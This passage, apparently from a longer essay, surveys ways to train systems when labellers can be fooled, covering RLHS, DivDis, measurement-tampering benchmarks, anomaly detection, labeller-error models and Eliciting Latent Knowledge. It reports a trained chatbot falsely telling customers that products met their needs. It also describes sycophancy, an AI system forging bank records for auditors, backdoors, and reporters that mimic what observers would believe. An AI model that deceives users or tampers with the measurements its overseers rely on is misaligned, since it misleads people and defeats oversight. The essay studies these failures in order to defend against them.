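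Standard RLHF already limits the search by subtracting a penalty that grows as the model's outputs become less like those of the model it started from. This can keep training away from strange outputs that only the reward model would rate highly. But the penalty depends on how much the outputs have changed, not on whether they have improved, so a correct answer that the original model would rarely have given gets a larger penalty than a wrong one it would often have given.

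## Getting labels for the cases that would fool the labeller

In the example with 10,000 objects, the intended concept fitted worse because the training set labelled 180 pieces of plastic as strawberries. If somebody cuts those objects open and corrects the labels, the intended concept matches every label and the observer-dependent concept gets 180 wrong. The observer-dependent concept predicts a positive label for 5,180 objects, and recording which 180 of them now have negative labels takes about 1,128 bits. The intended concept needs no extra bits, so its advantage is now almost exactly as large as the one the observer-dependent concept had before the correction.

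The corrections have to come from information that the woman at the button lacks. The builders can buy plastic strawberries and put them on the pedestal themselves, so they know the right label however good the imitation is. They can also use an expert test, such as cutting the object open, or wait, because a real strawberry rots within days.

### How many corrections it takes

Suppose the builders correct only m of the 180 wrong labels. The intended concept then conflicts with 180 − m labels and the observer-dependent concept with m, so the intended concept fits better only if m exceeds 90. About one accepted object in 29 is a replica, so builders who chose objects at random would have to cut open roughly 2,600 of the 5,180 accepted objects to find that many replicas.

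They need far fewer corrected labels if they keep them separate and use them to choose between two finished classifiers, one for each concept. A single accepted replica with a correct label is then enough, since the classifiers disagree about it.

The variety of examples matters too. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies learners that receive data from several environments, meaning sets of examples collected under different conditions. If the misleading features behave the same way in every environment, the learner may be unable to identify the intended features even with unlimited data. In one setting the paper analyses, doubling a measure of how much the environments differ cuts the required number of examples to a quarter. This suggests that builders will learn more from a few wax, plastic and marzipan strawberries than from hundreds of copies of one replica.

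The builders should also hide from the learner which objects they tested. If every tested object has a sticker, the rule "go by the test if there is a sticker, and otherwise by what the labeller would say" fits all the labels.

### Asking for a rating after the consequences

Some fakes become apparent when people use them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chatbots that give advice. In ordinary RLHF, a user rates the advice at the end of the conversation, when she can only predict how her decision will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the user does next and what results, and the labeller gives feedback after seeing the simulated outcome.

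In the main experiments, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. She scores −1 if she buys one without it and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable one, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. A large language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback, so no human labeller took part in training.

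With immediate feedback, a small chatbot trained by reinforcement learning achieved an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customer's average score was −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met her requirements when they didn't. With simulated hindsight, the rating fell to 0.41 and the customer's score rose to 0.18. The score was still 0.12 when the researchers simulated the outcomes with the small chatbot's own underlying model, which was less accurate.

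Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who saw replies generated in advance. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
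|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows why immediate ratings couldn't have told the builders which chatbot was better.

The products were invented, and a table determined whether each one met the requirement. Few real decisions have such a clear outcome. People who didn't buy anything also learned nothing more, so this kind of feedback wouldn't expose a chatbot that talked somebody out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated long-term consequences.

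Their theory shows how much depends on how far ahead the simulation looks. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, stopping after N steps can distort the comparison between two policies by up to

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9, that is about 3.1 out of a possible 10 after ten steps, and about 0.05 after fifty. A product that breaks after the simulation ends can still get a good rating.

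### Finding the items on which rival concepts disagree

Builders can't test every object, so it would help to know which ones are worth testing. Ambiguity identification is the idea that a learner should find several concepts that fit its labels and then query people about which one they meant.

A common method is to ask the labeller about the items on which a classifier is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why this fails when the classifier has learned a misleading pattern. Its uncertainty estimates depend on the same pattern, so it can be very confident and wrong. If a classifier has learned "looks like a strawberry", it will label a realistic plastic one with high confidence, and the method would never select that item for the labeller to check. A second classifier that disagreed would reveal the problem.

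*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes an algorithm that deliberately trains such rivals. One of its examples is a set of chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of the images show the thin drain that doctors use to treat the condition, so a classifier can learn to detect drains and then miss patients who haven't had treatment yet.

The algorithm, DivDis, trains one neural network with several outputs, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. It needs a labelled training set and a second, unlabelled set in which the misleading pattern no longer always holds. Every head has to match the training labels. On the unlabelled set, training pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers, by minimising their mutual information:

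I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where a and b are the answers of two heads. Suppose the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled ones show both animals equally often on both backgrounds. A head that recognises animals and a head that recognises backgrounds then have zero mutual information. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't do, because a head could say "camel" whenever the other says "cow" while relying on the same feature. Those two heads would have the maximum mutual information of one bit.

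DivDis then ranks the unlabelled items by how strongly the heads disagree, obtains correct labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example, a correct label for a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between the heads.

The researchers tested this on a version of the Waterbirds photographs in which the background predicted every training label. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%, which suggests that both had learned the background. With four extra labels, DivDis did better than two other methods with 128. It was less successful on the original version of CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, where its worst-group accuracy was 55%.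 A rival method reached 81% there when the researchers tuned it with labels for the misleading feature.

Convincing fakes are harder for this method than backgrounds. "Strawberry" and "what she would accept" give the same answer on most objects. On the 10,000 objects of the earlier example, they share about 0.89 bits of mutual information out of a possible 1, so the algorithm would push the heads away from this pair. It also looks only for concepts that fit the training labels. If those labels already include accepted replicas, the intended concept disagrees with 1.8% of them, and the builders must tolerate at least that much error to keep it as a candidate. The person who settles the disagreement also needs correct information. If the original labeller judges by eye, she will choose the head that accepts the fake.

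*Agree to Disagree*, a method from around the same time, also trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on unfamiliar data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate unlabelled set. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) also learns a set of concepts for cases where the misleading pattern fits every label. Selective disagreement seems to suit convincing fakes better than full independence does, because the rival concepts should differ on only a few objects.

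The minimum number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that, in systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, a learner needs at least logᵣ(k + 1) labels, rounded up, to pick one of k + 1 candidates when each label has r possible values. With yes-or-no labels, picking one of eight candidates takes at least three labels. The proof assumes that every label is correct.

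### Describing a fake instead of making one

A system that can make objects might try to resolve the ambiguity by putting a perfect plastic strawberry on the pedestal and seeing whether the labeller presses the button. She does, and the result counts in favour of the wrong concept. Yudkowsky points out that such experiments always favour the concept further downstream, because they interfere with the channel that was supposed to carry information about what people meant. A system that tests the concept "whatever presses the button" by pressing the button itself will also get a positive label.

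He suggests that the system should instead describe the case and ask about it. If it asks whether a plastic object that nobody could tell from a strawberry would count, the labeller can say no. She knows from the description that the object is plastic, which she couldn't have learned by looking at it.

This works only if the description is true and includes the fact that matters. A system that has learned to say what its labellers would believe might call the object a ripe strawberry, and the labeller's answer would then be as uninformative as the button press. She also has to understand the description, which is easy for plastic fruit and difficult for a complicated plan.

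Lee and colleagues tried something similar by showing people what each concept relied on. Each of their images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and both halves predicted the label. A visualisation showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew the task was about vehicles could choose the right head from one training image, without a new label. This kind of visualisation would help less with strawberries, because a head for strawberries and a head for things that look like them could both rely on the same patch of red.

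### Accepting only what resembles the training examples

If nobody can check the disputed items, the builders can tell the system to avoid them. One way is to use a conservative concept, which accepts only items close to the positive training examples. In Yudkowsky's example, a system whose training strawberries all came from the supermarket would buy the same brand from the same supermarket.

The system also rejects good items that are unusual, such as the strawberry from the windowsill pot. That may be acceptable for fetching fruit, but it is more serious when builders want a system to find a better way of doing something, since the better way will be unlike the examples.

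Conservatism also depends on how the system measures closeness to its training examples. A plastic strawberry is very close to them in colour and shape, and may be closer than a bruised real one, but it is far from them in weight and origin. Conservatism therefore gives no protection against replicas if the system measures closeness only by webcam image.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes comparing causes instead of appearances. The builders would find the normal explanation inside a model for why its predictions show, say, a diamond still in its vault, then check whether that explanation still applies in a new case. A strawberry on a windowsill could pass this test, because it looks like a strawberry for the usual reason.

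Results so far are mixed. In EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of the new methods based on a model's inner mechanisms consistently beat simpler ones that use only its activations. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that on tasks other than arithmetic, detection worked much worse with a second language model trained in the same way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reported strong results on image classifiers with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. Its best version averaged a benchmark score of 0.975 on one set of photographs, compared with 0.931 for the best older method. An attacker's trigger may be easier to detect than a mistake that labellers make naturally.

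### Benchmarks for faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies what a learner can do when only the easy items have reliable labels. It introduces four datasets in which every item comes with several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. The measurements are always right in the trusted part of each dataset, but in the untrusted part they can all be positive even though the outcome didn't occur, and the learner never gets the true answers for that part.

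One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one program where the measurements are faked, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has overwritten the shine and description measurements. The other datasets contain stories about an AI system with a profit target, rewritten texts, and programs that may pass their tests without being correct.

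The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of turning it into a detector. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random real success above a random fake, so guessing would score 0.5.

One technique uses fakes that fool only some of the measurements. If an item's measurements contradict each other, somebody has probably interfered with them. A probe learns to recognise such items from the model's internal activations, in the hope that it will also recognise interference that fooled every measurement. For example, a replica with a visible seam might fail the labeller's inspection but pass a colour sensor, and whatever marks it as plastic in the activations could also mark the 180 replicas that passed both.

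This technique worked best on the stories, though far from perfectly, and it beat the simple baselines on the rewritten texts. Four techniques beat those baselines on the vault programs, but none did on the programs with tests. That last dataset is the closest of the four to a problem developers already face, but its measurements were hard to predict and it lacked the half-failed fakes that this technique relies on. On the stories, some detectors trained on the trusted items ranked fakes above real successes, which shows that training on reliable labels for easy items doesn't necessarily produce a detector that works on hard ones.

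The models were small by 2026 standards, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Roger and colleagues also fixed the fakes in advance and did not search for ones that the detectors would miss, which they say future work should test. In a follow-up, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the team argues that detecting tampering is more likely to succeed than the general problem of training strong models on weak labels.

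### Whether every new labeller can be fooled in turn

If a laboratory replaces the woman at the button, Yudkowsky's worry about the third person with an override button applies to the laboratory and to any labeller added above it.

The objection is correct about which concept the labels identify, since "strawberry" and "what the laboratory would call a strawberry" fit the laboratory's labels equally well. But the builders are still better off than they were with the old labels, when Friedl and colleagues' first theorem applied and a capable system had to follow the labeller's mistakes. If the laboratory makes no mistakes in training, only their second theorem applies. Training then no longer penalises the intended concept, though it doesn't guarantee that the system will learn it.

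The objection is weaker as a claim about practice, because better tests make fakes harder to produce. A fake strawberry needs only the right colour and shape to pass by eye, but if it is also weighed, cut open and DNA-tested, it has to be so much like a real one that growing a strawberry may be easier. If so, a machine rewarded only for acceptance would grow strawberries. The builders can therefore use a labeller that can be fooled, as long as fooling it is harder than doing the job.

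Extra tests add less protection when one trick defeats them all. In one of Roger and colleagues' stories, the AI system plans to forge both the bank's website and the transaction records that an auditor would check. Provenance checks are vulnerable in the same way, because a system that can print supermarket receipts can fake evidence of where its strawberries came from.

Simulated hindsight is another partial answer. The simulator in RLHS doesn't receive the conversation when it predicts what a purchase will lead to, so the chatbot's claims can't bias that prediction. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation. But the chatbot could still exploit the simulator's existing mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a cheap television will last for decades, training will reward the chatbot for recommending it.

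How serious the regress is depends on what the system can do. A classifier that learns from stored labels for objects that people chose can't tamper with the laboratory. If the laboratory's verdict becomes the reward for a machine that makes the objects, training will select for whatever the laboratory misses, and the builders will need to keep improving the laboratory's tests.

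## Modelling the labeller's errors

Builders who can't get corrected labels for the fakes can instead try to work out how the labeller goes wrong and allow for it. They treat each label as the joint product of what the object is and an error process that turns this into a button press. For an object x with true category c,

P(label | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(label | c, x),

where the sum runs over the possible categories. The first factor is the concept and the second is the error process. The builders fit both to the labels, discard the error process and keep the concept.

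### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for modelling labellers' errors while working on patient records. Their method uses disagreements between observers to estimate how often each one makes mistakes when nobody knows the true answers. If labellers make their mistakes independently, someone who often disagrees with the others is probably wrong more often than they are.

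The model has a table of error rates for each labeller, which gives the probability of each answer for each true category. It also has an overall share for each category. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Guess each object's category, usually from the share of labellers who chose it.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each labeller's error rates and the share of strawberries.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each object is a strawberry.
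4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In the documentation for a modern implementation, the `DawidSkene` class in Toloka's crowdkit library, step 2 is the M-step and step 3 the E-step of expectation-maximisation (EM). Dawid and Skene describe this general method as "slow but sure".

Suppose that half the objects are strawberries, and that the current estimates put labeller A's error rate at 5% and those of B and C at 30%. A calls an object a strawberry and the other two say it isn't. The odds that it is one are

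(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 3.5,

or a probability of about 78%, so the algorithm overrules the majority. In the next round, the object counts as 0.78 of a strawberry that B and C missed and 0.22 of something else that A wrongly accepted.

Fitting this model takes at least three labellers. Three labellers answering a yes-or-no question can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model then has seven unknowns, which are the share of strawberries and two error rates for each labeller. Two labellers would give only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

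Even with three labellers, every solution has an opposite that fits the labels equally well. In the opposite solution, strawberries and non-strawberries are swapped, so every labeller is usually wrong. Builders rule it out by assuming that labellers are right more often than not.

### When labellers make the same mistake

If three labellers each mislabel 10% of objects at random and independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same object:

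3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Now suppose that a replica fools each of them 90% of the time. The majority accepts it with probability

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%.

Dawid and Skene's algorithm has the same weakness as majority voting, because it assumes that labellers make mistakes independently of each other, given an object's true category. Suppose three labellers judge the earlier 10,000 objects, and their only mistake is that each accepts 90% of the replicas. All three will accept about 146 of the 200 replicas. If the positive category contains only real strawberries, each labeller has wrongly accepted 3.6% of the 5,000 other objects. Independent errors at that rate would produce a unanimous mistake on only about 0.2 objects. The algorithm therefore fits the labels much better by putting nearly all the replicas in the positive category. It will then estimate that each labeller misses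 about 0.3% of the strawberries, and the builders will think their labellers are excellent.

Replacing one of the three labellers with someone who weighs every object doesn't help by itself. She rejects all 200 replicas, but the other two still both accept most of them, so the algorithm counts her rejections as missed strawberries and estimates that she misses about 3% of them. The builders have to specify that her labels are more accurate.

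### Models that learn the labellers' habits

Neural networks can learn individual people's habits even when nobody intends them to. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this on three language datasets with BERT, then a strong language model. Hired workers had written the examples, so the model could learn from their writing style as well as their answers.

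Adding the identity of each example's writer to BERT's input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs. Accuracy also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could have been chance. BERT could also identify CommonsenseQA's five most productive writers from their text, with scores between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1.

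The researchers then tested the model on writers who had written none of its training examples. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than in a random split of the same size, for all five groups of writers they tried. Results on CommonsenseQA and MNLI were mixed. Some writers might have written harder questions, so the researchers took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the writer's habits. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, perhaps because that dataset is larger and its examples are spread more evenly among writers. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test data.

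The later study *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the button press, because people only rated existing texts. The researchers used 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people to train Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict how a particular person would rate a text for qualities such as offensiveness or politeness. Giving the model each person's identification number improved its predictions much more than giving it their age, gender, race and education. For people who weren't in the training data, neither meaningfully improved predictions over the text alone. The demographic details had mostly helped with people whose combination of details was unique, so the combination worked like an identification number.

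An error model fitted to one labeller may be of little use for another. Many differences between labellers, such as how funny they find a joke, aren't errors. A model can learn that one person gives higher ratings than another without learning which of them, if either, is mistaken.

### Two explanations for the same labels

At least two explanations fit the labels in the original training set of 10,000 objects when there is only one labeller, or when several labellers share a blind spot.

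| | Real strawberries, fallible labeller | Strawberry-looking things, perfect labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Is a strawberry | Looks like a strawberry to her |
| Error process | Accepts replicas without a visible seam | None |
| Predicted label for a strawberry | yes | yes |
| Predicted label for a replica without a seam | yes | yes |
| Predicted label for a replica with a seam | no | no |
| Predicted label for anything else | no | no |

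On its own, the intended concept got 180 of these labels wrong. Adding an error process removes that disadvantage, but it doesn't give the intended concept any lead. By Bayes' rule,

P(first | labels) / P(second | labels) = P(first) / P(second),

because both explanations give the labels the same probability. More labels from the same woman leave this ratio where it was. The builders' preference for one explanation has to come from somewhere else, and simplicity is an obvious candidate.

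### Why simplicity does not choose between them

Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem for goals in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what people want from what they do. If people make systematic mistakes, the method also has to infer how they get from their goals to their actions.

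Armstrong and Mindermann call a person's full pattern of behaviour the policy π, their goals the reward function R, and the process that turns goals into behaviour the planner p. The planner includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if

p(R) = π.

For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show that several absurd pairs of planner and reward function are about as simple as any pair can be, so simplicity does not identify the true pair either. Each of these absurd pairs has a close parallel in labelling.

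| Planner and reward | Description of the person | Parallel for the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic planner, real goals | Pursues her goals and makes some mistakes | Means strawberries and is sometimes fooled |
| Perfect planner, reward for doing whatever she does | Wants to act exactly as she does | Means whatever she accepts and is never wrong |
| Planner that ignores goals, no reward | Wants nothing and would act this way anyway | Would press the same buttons whatever she meant |
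| Realistic planner and real goals, both reversed | Wants the opposite and pursues it backwards | Means non-strawberries and always answers the wrong way round |

They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a pair explains the behaviour, applying p to R reproduces that behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the second and third rows consist of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. The pair in the last row only adds two minus signs to the realistic pair, so its complexity is almost the same.

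Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the realistic pair is more complex than the absurd ones because it must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference.

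This part of the argument is weaker for the woman at the button. "Strawberries, but good replicas fool her" may be about as short as any other description of what she does. If so, the builders still have no reason to choose the intended concept.

The result depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which a single character encodes the realistic pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

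### Assumptions that can separate a goal from an error

To choose a pair, builders need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as assumptions about what a person is likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Builders can't derive these from behaviour alone. People rely on them whenever they judge that a friend tried and failed at something, not that the friend wanted to fail.

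A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so the more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is. This works well for slips of the finger, but it gives wrong results when mistakes are systematic. A labeller who accepts the same replica every day will look like someone who wants replicas.

Information about how a person decides can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and have judged from his manner that he will. These goals are opposites, but either would lead her to call. If we could see that her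 decision used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we could conclude that she wanted the money, though we would need to know which part of her thinking represents the cards.

Asking whether the labeller would take her label back also relies on the assumption that she judges better once she knows more. Her labels don't establish this, because someone who meant "looks like a strawberry from across the room" could have given the same labels and would have no reason to take them back.

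### Crediting feedback to what the labeller believed

Another way to supply the missing assumption is to specify what the labeller believes about each case. When she approved of the robot hand in front of the ball, she believed it was holding the ball. A builder who knows this can infer from her approval that she likes grasping, and then reward actual grasping.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea mathematically. The earlier work by Lang and colleagues, which identified deceptive inflation and overjustification, represented a belief as probabilities over entire sequences of events. Lang and Forré consider that unrealistic for people, so they use features, such as "contains a syntax error". Their belief model specifies two numbers for each feature i of a case x:

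- λᵢ(x), how strongly the feature is really present;
- εᵢ(x), how strongly the labeller believes it is present.

If Rᵢ is how much she likes the feature, then

true value of x = Σ λᵢ(x) Rᵢ

her rating of x = Σ εᵢ(x) Rᵢ.

Builders who know both λ and ε can use her ratings to solve for R and then calculate the true values.

In one of their examples, a labeller rates four programs. These are the strengths she believes each feature to have:

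| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Program D contains a security vulnerability, but she hasn't noticed it. Since the first column is all zeros, her ratings would be the same whatever she thought of vulnerabilities, so the builders might infer that she likes them. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, which consists of all the differences between value functions that fit the same feedback.

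The ambiguity disappears if the builders add program E, which has a vulnerability she does notice. Suppose she rates D at 2 and E at −8 (the ratings are invented), and believes they differ only in the vulnerability. She therefore values a vulnerability at −10. The builders can then correct her rating of D to its true value, 2 − 10 = −8, although she still thinks the program is fine.

A belief model is called complete if it has no ambiguity. This holds whenever the features of every possible case can be written as a weighted sum of the features the labeller believes she sees in the cases she rates. So she can often miss a kind of fault, as long as she sometimes notices it. If no labeller ever recognises a certain kind of fake, their ratings won't show what they think of it.

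Nobody has an exact list of a labeller's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré ask when another model can replace the true model. A model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true model allows. If the covering model is also complete, builders can use it to recover the correct values without knowing the true model. A more flexible model can more easily cover the true one, but a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

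They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The labeller looks from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one. She wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care which way round the scene is. A model with a separate value for every position covers her model, and it is complete if mirror-image positions must have the same value. Without that requirement, values of +1 for one position and −1 for its mirror image cancel out in every rating, so the ratings can't rule them out.

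Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal activations of a large pretrained model. To represent the labeller's beliefs, the builders could show the model only what she saw, tell it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They would train a linear probe to predict her ratings from the resulting activations, then apply the same probe to the activations of the full model, which sees the whole case.

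They present this as a preliminary idea and haven't tested it. They warn that telling a model to imitate a person may change its answers without changing its internal representations. If the model still represented a replica as plastic while imitating the labeller, the probe would learn that she likes plastic.

### Telling the model how reliable each judgement is

Builders can describe the labeller to the model and rely on it to generalise, instead of calculating a correction themselves. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the judge to each training prompt. Once the model is in use, the prompt describes an ideal judge. They hope the model will associate the errors in its training data with the flawed judges and avoid those errors when the prompt describes a better one.

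Their first experiment used political writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered thousands of requests from the viewpoint of four editors: one strongly progressive, one moderately progressive, one moderately conservative and one strongly conservative. It wrote a strong answer when the request suited the editor's politics and a weak one when it didn't. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these answers in three ways: with no description of the editor, with the correct description, and with descriptions assigned at random. They included the random descriptions to check whether extra text in the prompt was enough to make a difference.

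The test prompt described an unbiased judge, which had never appeared in training. For each of 1,350 new pairs of requests from opposite political sides, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the two answers and decided whether the model had treated both sides alike.

| Model | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No description in training | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Random descriptions | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Correct descriptions | 64.8% | 0.5% |
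| No extra training | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Correct descriptions clearly helped compared with the two controls. But the original model, given the same request to be unbiased, was more even-handed than any of the trained ones, though it refused more often. Harris and colleagues answer that the original model wasn't trained on the biased data, so its result can't show whether the method recovers from such data. Still, a builder who only wanted even-handed answers would have done better by not training the model. The researchers also warn that Haiku may favour the style of Sonnet, a closely related model that wrote the training data.

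The second experiment dealt with sycophancy. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, which is wrong half the time, and the model says whether it is correct. A number s sets how much the simulated judge rewards agreement:

| Model's reply | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "You are correct" | the larger of 1 and s | s |
| "You are incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and appeared in the prompt as a "suggestibility level" of 33% to 100%. In the test, the level in the prompt was 0%. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nine times under each condition, changing only the random seed.

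| Model | Wrongly agrees with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No level in training | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random levels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct levels | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| No extra training | 47.4% | 52.6% |

The averages for correct levels combine two different outcomes. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to follow the stated level, while in the other three it kept the original model's sycophancy. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 19.3 points across the nine runs, compared with 2.8 points for the runs with no level.

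The controls in this experiment are also easy to beat. Since s averages 1, a model that doesn't know the level earns as much on average by agreeing with a wrong answer as by correcting it. The model with correct levels could learn more, because correcting the user earned a higher reward at any level below about 67%. Training had already rewarded correcting the user when judges were fairly strict, and the test at 0% only extended that pattern. Training with s always above 1 would be a harder test, because agreeing with a wrong answer would then always earn the higher reward.

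Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that the descriptions may be inaccurate. They reply that describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback. The second is that the model may infer that the ideal judge doesn't exist and keep answering for the judges it has learned about. They expect the description to affect its answers to some extent, but are uncertain.

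In both experiments, the description stated the direction of the error, such as a conservative bias or a tendency to accept agreement. Builders who don't know about the plastic strawberries can't write "accepts good replicas". They could still write that the labeller looked at each object for three seconds from two metres away, and then ask the model for the verdict of someone who knows what every object is made of. The model would have to work out which mistakes the labeller was likely to make, and neither experiment tested that.

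## Penalising concepts that depend on a model of the labeller

A classifier needs some kind of model of the labeller to predict what she will accept, but it doesn't need one to recognise strawberries. Builders could therefore keep the same labels and penalise the classifier for using such a model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through several such penalties and, for each one, describes a situation in which it would fail.

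### A diamond in a vault

Their example is an imaginary vault with a diamond inside, a camera, and a lot of machinery for stopping thieves. A program called the predictor uses the camera images so far and a proposed series of actions for the machinery to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted images, and a search looks for actions that lead to images they would like. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan might let a thief leave a copy of the diamond on the pedestal, or put up a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond.

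A predictor that correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after such a theft must somehow represent the theft. The builders therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. The builders train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak system operates the vault and labellers can see exactly what happened.

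At least two reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor itself represents as true, while the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the images:

direct translator: predictor's state → human concepts → answer

human simulator: predictor's state → predicted images → person's conclusion → answer

Christiano and colleagues suppose that people and the predictor both make inferences with Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose arrows show how variables depend on one another. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator would find the points that contain the diamond in the predictor's network and check whether they are inside the vault.

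If labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the translator does. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they think builders can reduce such mistakes, for example by rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter. They add that a training method that favoured the translator could tolerate some errors. If the translator needed only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable. The 1.8% error rate in the earlier strawberry example is 180 times one in 10,000.

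"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers getting better labels: a person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9, which the observers don't think of. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this case wrong, but one that simulates a person who checks all 100 weaknesses gets it right. That reporter is still a human simulator, and it would miss an attack based on physics nobody knows.

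The penalties therefore depend on how a reporter computes its answers. Training minimises

error on the labels + penalty,

so if both reporters match every label, the one with the smaller penalty wins. Christiano and colleagues reject a penalty as soon as they find one plausible situation where it fails, even an unlikely one. Their counterexamples show that a penalty can't guarantee a direct translator, but not how often it would produce one.

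### Preferring the simpler reporter

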